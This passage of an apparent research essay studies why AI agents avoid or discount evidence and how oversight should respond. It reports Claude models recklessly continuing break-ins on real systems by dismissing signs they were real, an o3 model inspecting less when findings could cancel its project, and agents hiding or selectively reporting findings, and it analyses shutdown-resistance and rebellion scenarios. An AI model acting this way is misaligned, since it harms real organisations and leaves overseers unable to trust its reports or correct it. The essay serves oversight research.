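| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, the description of a command that would have given the agent the answer appeared in 97.5% of runs with the open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model used the command in only 0.5%. Effort can't explain this, because the agent needed to run only that one command. Nor can a threat to the agent's payoff, because using the solution could only raise its score.

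The evidence suggests that agents left the solution alone through inattention, not because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after each time an agent saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and in the great majority of cases the solution didn't appear in the reasoning at all. When the experimenters put the solution in the user's request or in the agent's first step of reasoning, agents used it and solved many more tasks. However, written reasoning can leave out what affects a choice, as Tafveez's results show.

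More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. An agent deliberately avoiding the solution would have no obvious reason to use it more often after thinking for longer. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for what they expect and overlook the rest. None of the three kinds of training they tried corrected this.

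### Discounting evidence that a system is real

Agents can also notice evidence and explain it away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks.

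Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the models' behavior. It called one biased reasoning, which its earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, had called motivated reasoning. That post described the other as a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, so they don't show models withholding knowledge from their overseers. The assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

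Of the four explanations, a payoff threat seems the most plausible here. The models already had the evidence, so difficulty in getting it wasn't the obstacle, and they considered it before dismissing it, so they hadn't overlooked it. If a model had accepted that the systems were real, it would have had to abandon its task. Of these cases, this is the closest to moral wiggle room, although the models distorted the evidence instead of avoiding it.

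The models had some reason to believe they were in a simulation, since their instructions stated it. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the systems are real. The odds that they are real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A model that reasoned perfectly could still think it was probably in a simulation. Continuing the attack despite a 17% chance of harming a real organization would be reckless, but it wouldn't require any bias in how the model reads evidence.

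Recklessness seems to have played a part in at least one case. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), one model continued after recognizing that the system was probably real, while another stopped. To measure biased judgment separately from recklessness, an experimenter could show models the same evidence in a task they could finish whether or not the systems were real. If the models then judged the systems more likely to be real, the goal of finishing the original task had probably distorted their judgment. Anthropic has arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently.

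### How language models treat risk

Current models' attitudes to risk might give them a reason to avoid information, even if they seldom do so. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, to find the sure amount that each model treated as equivalent to the gamble.

OpenAI's models have moved toward ranking gambles by their average payoff. In place of a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, with an average of 10, GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 would accept about 9.5, the score a risk-neutral model would get on the experimenters' scale. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than GPT-5.6, valuing the gamble at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and 8.0 when playing for a human. Its answers also depended more on the wording and layout of the question.

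All four leading models tested with larger stakes became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the gamble at about 10% below its average payoff when that average was $10, and at 24% below when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%.

An agent can be cautious in this way without being averse to information. An expected-utility maximizer is cautious if each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, and by Good's theorem it still has no reason to avoid free information. Caution rose with the stakes, which suggests that the declining value of extra dollars explains at least part of it. The payoffs in these gambles were half and one and a half times the average. If every dollar were worth the same to a risk-weighted agent, it would value such a gamble at ½ + r(½) times the average, so its discount would be the same fraction of the average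 at every stake.

Even if all of the caution came from risk-weighting, most of it would be too mild to make an agent avoid information in the example with L1 and L2. Suppose the risk function is r(p) = pᵏ. An agent with a discount of 10% has an r(½) of 0.4 and prefers L2 from the start, so it has no reason to avoid finding out whether state 3 holds. An agent would refuse to find out only if its discount were between about 19% and 27%. Sonnet 5's discount is in that range at $10 million, but not at $10.

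A direct test would have to check whether models satisfy the independence axiom, and gambles with two equally likely payoffs can't test that. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study that tested the axioms behind expected utility, including independence, and found widespread violations, but far fewer when models reasoned for longer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also tested independence and three other axioms, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering.

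Earlier models showed the opposite trend, with answers becoming more human-like. Bini and colleagues asked each model six questions about preferences and classed one of Claude 2's answers as human-like, three of Claude 3 Haiku's and four of Claude 3 Opus's. These models came out before most models routinely reasoned at length. Reasoning makes it easier to calculate an expected value, which may explain why the trend has reversed.

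Such results are easy to misread, partly because two axioms have similar names. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that, of the six axioms it tested, models satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. That axiom concerns whether adding a third option changes how an agent chooses between the first two. Wakker's argument depends on the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries, so violating independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't imply that a model will refuse information. The paper also found that models consistently preferred stochastically dominant options, which is some reason to expect them to accept perfect information.

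The second complication is randomness. A common test asks an agent to choose between a safe prize and a riskier, larger one, then scales down the chances of both and asks again. An expected-utility maximizer should make the same choice both times. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that the test is biased against expected utility if choices are partly random. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the safe prize and picks it 90% of the time. When the chances are lower, less is at stake, so it picks the safer option only 60% of the time. It will then switch from safe to risky in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and from risky to safe in only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The agent appears to have the preferences Allais described, even though it doesn't. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can produce the same pattern.

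Prompts can also change how a model weighs probabilities. Tak and colleagues estimated the weights used by the small model Qwen3-4B. Normally they were close to the actual probabilities, as expected utility requires. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it gave even high probabilities of winning very little weight, and its weighting curve bent in the same direction as r(p) = p². A model that consistently weighed probabilities this way could have a reason to refuse free evidence. Tak and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen3-4B would refuse it.

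### Ambiguity aversion in a small model

Tak and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds, much as in Ellsberg's experiment. The model nearly always chose the known odds, although the question was neutrally worded and the bets had equal expected values.

Because the bets were matched, the model gave up nothing by choosing the known odds, so even a tiny preference could have produced this result. An experimenter could measure how strong the preference is by lowering the known chance to 45%, then 40%, and so on until the model switched to the unknown odds.

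A strong preference for known odds still wouldn't show that the model avoids evidence. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, the ambiguous report didn't put most of the ambiguity-averse people off their bet. Qwen3-4B might behave the same way, or it might have learned from human writing that the known urn is the usual answer to Ellsberg's question.

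## Designing oversight for agents that may not want to know

Some researchers want AI agents to be averse to risk or ambiguity, or to have incomplete preferences, because such agents may be less likely to resist their overseers. Whether these agents would also avoid evidence depends on how the designer makes them cautious.

### Objectives chosen for safety

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that people can cheaply buy off a system that turns out to have the wrong goals. Suppose such a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If every unit of resources is worth the same to it, only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it loyal. Forethought's main example is a system that values wealth of w dollars at

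$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}.$$

This system would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of everything.

The system maximizes expected utility, ranking options as the entropic risk measure does. Good's theorem therefore applies, and the system has no reason to refuse free information. In some choices it would pay more for information than a risk-neutral agent would. Offered either a sure $40 or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, it would pay up to about $25.60 to see the result before choosing, while a risk-neutral agent would pay up to $20.

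The drawback is that it also wants information its overseers would rather it didn't have, such as whether a rebellion would succeed. Knowing this, it would rebel if the rebellion would succeed and take the $394 offer otherwise. By the formula above, it would pay about $69 to find out. Forethought accepts that small payments won't restrain a system that is nearly certain of winning, and a system like this has a reason to seek that certainty.

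Training may also produce a different kind of caution than intended. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula, and trained four open models to act as if they had read them. The models were meant, for example, to take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

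An agent that combined Forethought's formula with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would make both choices correctly and could still refuse free evidence. Only closer choices would reveal the difference. The intended agent takes the coin flip over a sure $37, whereas the risk-weighted one would take any sure amount above about $17 instead of the flip. One of the trained models, Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every such close choice. Dhoot and colleagues found that it answered without calculating, so this isn't evidence of risk-weighting in particular, but a developer should check for risk-weighting before relying on the guarantee that comes with expected utility.

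The training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, so a developer who trains for risk aversion should check for present bias. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that caution learned from small gambles carries over only partly to enormous ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Risk Averse AIs* worries instead that caution could spread so far that a scheming system would be afraid to make a deal.

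Another reason to build cautious agents is to match the people they serve. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a series of reports from the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that people often don't maximize expected utility and that most are at least moderately risk-averse. But an agent that copied a user's Allais preferences would also copy the reason to refuse evidence. It would be safer to show the user the evidence and let them apply their own attitude to risk, although this takes their time.

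The case for ambiguity aversion is that designers can't list everything that might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealized agent that judges each policy by its worst expected reward across a set of models of the world. If the set is large enough, the agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. But a larger set can also make the agent avoid evidence. In the earlier coin-and-ball example, the agent starts paying to avoid the message once its set includes probabilities for green below 40% or above 60%.

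Pessimism also discourages exploration, so Cohen lets the agent hand control to a mentor, who may be human. The agent can then learn from situations it wouldn't have entered on its own. But the chance that the agent defers falls toward zero over time, so an overseer who wants it to keep learning would then have to keep supplying evidence.

### POST agents and news about shutdown

Elliott Thornley's proposal for incomplete preferences is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one way the agent's existence could go, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent may prefer earning $5 to earning $3 if it will shut down on Tuesday either way. But it has no preference between any trajectory that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Wednesday.

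With some further conditions, Thornley derives an agent that scores an option separately for each possible shutdown date and then combines the scores using fixed weights. The agent ignores how likely each date is, so it never gives up anything to delay shutdown.

To see whether an agent would benefit from learning when it will be shut down, suppose shutdown will come either tonight or tomorrow night, and the two dates have equal weight. The agent can earn $1 today or make an investment that pays $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The investment scores (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and the dollar scores 1, so the agent invests.

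Suppose someone now offers the agent a forecast of the shutdown date that is right 99% of the time. Even if the forecast is "tonight", tomorrow is still possible, so the agent still gives the two dates equal weight and invests. The forecast can't change its choice, so the agent won't pay to get it or to avoid it. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that assigned each date a 50% probability would pay up to 48.5 cents for the forecast.

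The proposal is meant to produce this indifference, but an indifferent agent would have no reason to spend a minute opening its inbox to find a shutdown order. The order therefore has to take effect without the agent looking for it.

The agent may want to avoid news that bears on both its work and its shutdown. Suppose a job costs $1 today and pays $3 tomorrow, but only if the agent is still running and a client has ordered the work. The client tends to order just before the operators replace the agent. The client has placed an order in 90% of the cases where shutdown comes tonight and in 10% of the cases where it comes tomorrow.

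| What the agent does | Score if shutdown is tonight | Score if shutdown is tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the job without checking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the job without checking | −1 | −0.7 | −0.85 |
| Checks, and takes the job if there is an order | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.35 |

Without checking, the agent declines the job. If it finds an order, the job scores −1 if shutdown is tonight and 2 if it is tomorrow, an average of 0.5, so the agent takes the job. It doesn't count the order as evidence that shutdown is near. If it can predict this, it would pay up to 35 cents not to find out whether the client has ordered. An expected-utility maximizer that initially thought the two dates equally likely would count the order as evidence that shutdown is near and decline.

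Resolute choice would remove this aversion, since the agent could check and still decline the job. But the ability to commit is dangerous in a POST agent. Thornley describes a case in which, before a coin toss, the agent builds a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands heads, even though the agent itself wouldn't resist after seeing heads. He expects such cases to be rare because building the robot uses resources. A designer who gives the agent stronger ways to bind itself reduces the resources this kind of commitment takes.

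Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the lost performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gives an agent more time. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but chose between the short and long games at random. The loss grows without limit as the coins available in the longer game increase. Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be better off not having paid, whether or not he ends up in jail. The agent's wish to avoid the client's order also comes from ignoring how its actions and evidence relate to the shutdown date.

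Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for disobeying one. Whether this leads the agent to seek or avoid instructions depends on how the priority is worded. If it covers every instruction a person gives, the agent should keep checking for new ones, since even a tiny chance of missing one outweighs the whole task. If it covers only instructions the agent has received, an agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to avoid receiving them.

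### Rules that apply only once someone knows

Rules for people and companies can have the same flaw. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) studies a manager who looks after a component, such as part of a bridge. An intact component has a 4% chance of becoming damaged in each period, and a damaged one has a 12% chance of failing. Failure is obvious but damage is not. A repair costs half as much as a failure for the manager, but only a quarter as much for society.

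A regulator who counts society's costs requires a repair whenever the probability of damage is above 35%. Without this rule, the manager would wait until the probability reached about 60%. The manager can get a free but unreliable reading of the component's condition and must share it with the regulator.

A simplified version with a single decision shows why the manager may refuse. In units of the cost of one failure, a repair costs 0.5 and leaving a damaged component alone costs an average of 0.83. The probability of damage is now 33%, and a reading will move it to either 40% or 26%, with equal probability.

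| Probability of damage | Manager's expected cost without the rule | Manager's expected cost under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 33% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Without the rule, the manager would leave the component alone after either reading, so the reading is worth nothing. Under the rule, the reading has a 50% chance of forcing a repair that adds 0.17 to the manager's costs, so the manager would pay up to 0.08 to avoid the reading. In Li and Pozzi's full model, which covers many periods, a reading just below the threshold also costs the manager about 0.08.

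In the full model, as long as nothing fails and the manager takes no readings, the probability of damage rises toward one third but never exceeds it. A manager who starts with an intact component and never takes a reading will therefore never have to repair it before it fails. The probability also settles just below the threshold, where the manager most wants to avoid readings.

Just above the threshold, the manager overvalues readings. At 37%, the rule already requires a repair. A reading might lower the probability to 30%, which would lift that requirement. In the simplified version, the manager would therefore give up as much as 0.125 for the reading, even though it wouldn't change the manager's decision if there were no rule.

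The manager is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Good's theorem doesn't apply because a bad reading removes the option of leaving the component alone. The same would be true of an AI system that must halt, report or fix a problem only once it knows the problem exists. The drop in o3's inspections when a finding could cancel its project fits this pattern.

One remedy is to make the rule more lenient for agents that gather information. Li and Pozzi calculate that if readings will keep coming, society would do best to wait until the probability of damage reaches 44%, or 52% if the readings are more precise. A manager under these higher thresholds has less reason to avoid readings. An AI developer could likewise let an agent that checks its work fix minor problems without delaying the launch. This wouldn't help if the agent and its overseer disagreed about serious problems, since the overseer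 couldn't safely relax the rule for those.

Another remedy is to require the agent to check, but it may still be able to choose how. In the simplified version, a reading that could move the probability only to 32% or 34% would satisfy the requirement but never trigger a repair. The rule therefore has to specify how good the check must be, and someone has to pay for the check even when it is unlikely to find anything.

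The overseer can also assume the worst when no check is made. If the regulator treated an uninspected component as damaged, the manager would face a certain repair cost of 0.5 without a reading and an expected cost of 0.36 with one. The manager would then pay up to 0.14 to get the reading, instead of up to 0.08 to avoid it. This assumption is wasteful when no reading is available, because it forces repairs that nobody would otherwise have chosen.

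### Checks, logs and missing records

If the manager could take readings in secret, it would have no reason to avoid them, but it would have a reason to hide the bad ones. A log that an agent can't edit stops the agent from hiding what it found, but the agent may then stop collecting information. Such logs therefore work best alongside required checks.

A log should also record what the agent could have read. If it lists only opened files, the overseer can't tell whether the agent declined a test result or was never offered it. An entry showing that the system offered the result and the agent didn't open it gives the overseer something to investigate. Recording every offer does add many harmless entries, since agents skip most files for good reasons.

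The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Automatic logging makes concealment harder, but it doesn't by itself require a system to look for problems.

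AI developers already keep their own extensive records, such as the transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models. But Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, so the usefulness of even a complete log depends on how well someone searches it.

An overseer can treat a missing record as bad news. By the unravelling argument, this gives an agent with good news a reason to show it. This approach fails if the agent may have had nothing to report, as in the earlier example of the missing note. Before presuming the worst, an overseer should check whether the agent had access to the information and whether the logging system was working.

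Paying for reports can cause selective reporting too. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40%, and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the seller's reward depends on how useful the report seems as soon as the buyer reads it, the seller earns more by leaving out the second fact. On the usual logarithmic measure of accuracy, the first fact alone seems to improve the buyer's forecast by 0.31, and the two together by only 0.04.

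An AI agent that earns a higher grade for striking reports would benefit from omitting context that makes them less striking. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buyer inspect further information about a report before deciding what the report is worth. An overseer could similarly withhold the grade until another reviewer has searched the full log. This takes longer, and it fails if the reviewer can't find the missing context.

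### A proposed test for information aversion

These measures address different causes, so an overseer needs to know which cause is at work. The following test is a proposal. Tafveez varied the price of looking at evidence, and Tak and colleagues gave a small model an Ellsberg choice, but neither study measured what a model would give up to avoid seeing a free finding.

In the test, a finding arrives automatically unless the agent pays to block it. The experimenter varies the price from zero upward and records the most that the agent will pay. Paying even a little is much better evidence that the agent wants to avoid the finding than declining to look, because an agent that was merely inattentive or reluctant to spend effort would do nothing. The agent should first describe what the finding could reveal, to show that it has understood the offer.

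The experimenter makes the same offer of information either before the agent chooses or after its choice is final. The decisions can come from the examples in earlier sections, with one unit of utility worth 100 points. For each decision, the agent also makes a companion choice without any offer.

| Possible mechanism | Most it would pay to block the finding before choosing | Most it would pay after its choice is final | Companion choice |
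|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing | Nothing | No Allais or Ellsberg pattern |
| Risk-weighting with r(p) = p² | 14 points, with L1 and L2 | Nothing | Allais pattern |
| Maxmin rule | 10 points, with the coin and the ball | Nothing | Ellsberg pattern |
| Present bias with β = ½ | 25 points, with the unpleasant task | Nothing | Reverses its plan when the earlier reward comes due |
| Utility from its own beliefs | Depends on how useful the finding is | More than nothing | No particular pattern |

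The finding that arrives after the agent's choice should resolve all the remaining uncertainty at once. An agent that nests its risk measure may dislike learning in stages even when it has nothing left to decide, so partial news would make it look like an agent that cares about its beliefs.

Another condition would let the agent bind itself to a plan before the finding arrives. If it then stops avoiding the finding, its concern was probably what it would do with the information, whereas if it continues, it probably dislikes the information itself.

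The test needs two controls. In the first, the experimenter offers to block a message that is irrelevant to the decision, because some people in Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment gave up money to avoid a report even though they had no reason to under the theory. The second is the repair rule, under which even an expected-utility maximizer should give up as many as 8 points to avoid a reading. An agent that gives up none may not be thinking ahead, in which case its willingness to receive findings elsewhere would be weak evidence of what it wants.

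An agent that accepts one finding might still refuse others. With L1 and L2, an agent with mild risk-weighting never refuses, so the experimenter should vary the prizes to cover weaker and stronger attitudes to risk. The experimenter should also repeat each choice many times with the options in different orders, since random answers can produce the Allais pattern.

The format should vary too. Dhoot and colleagues placed some gambles inside larger pieces of work and had models act on other gambles through software tools. When the researchers replaced the menu of options with an open-ended budget, models trained on menus often answered in their old format and put everything on the gamble. A model that has seen many questions about urns and lottery tickets might give the textbook answer to those and still leave a failing test result unopened during a real task.
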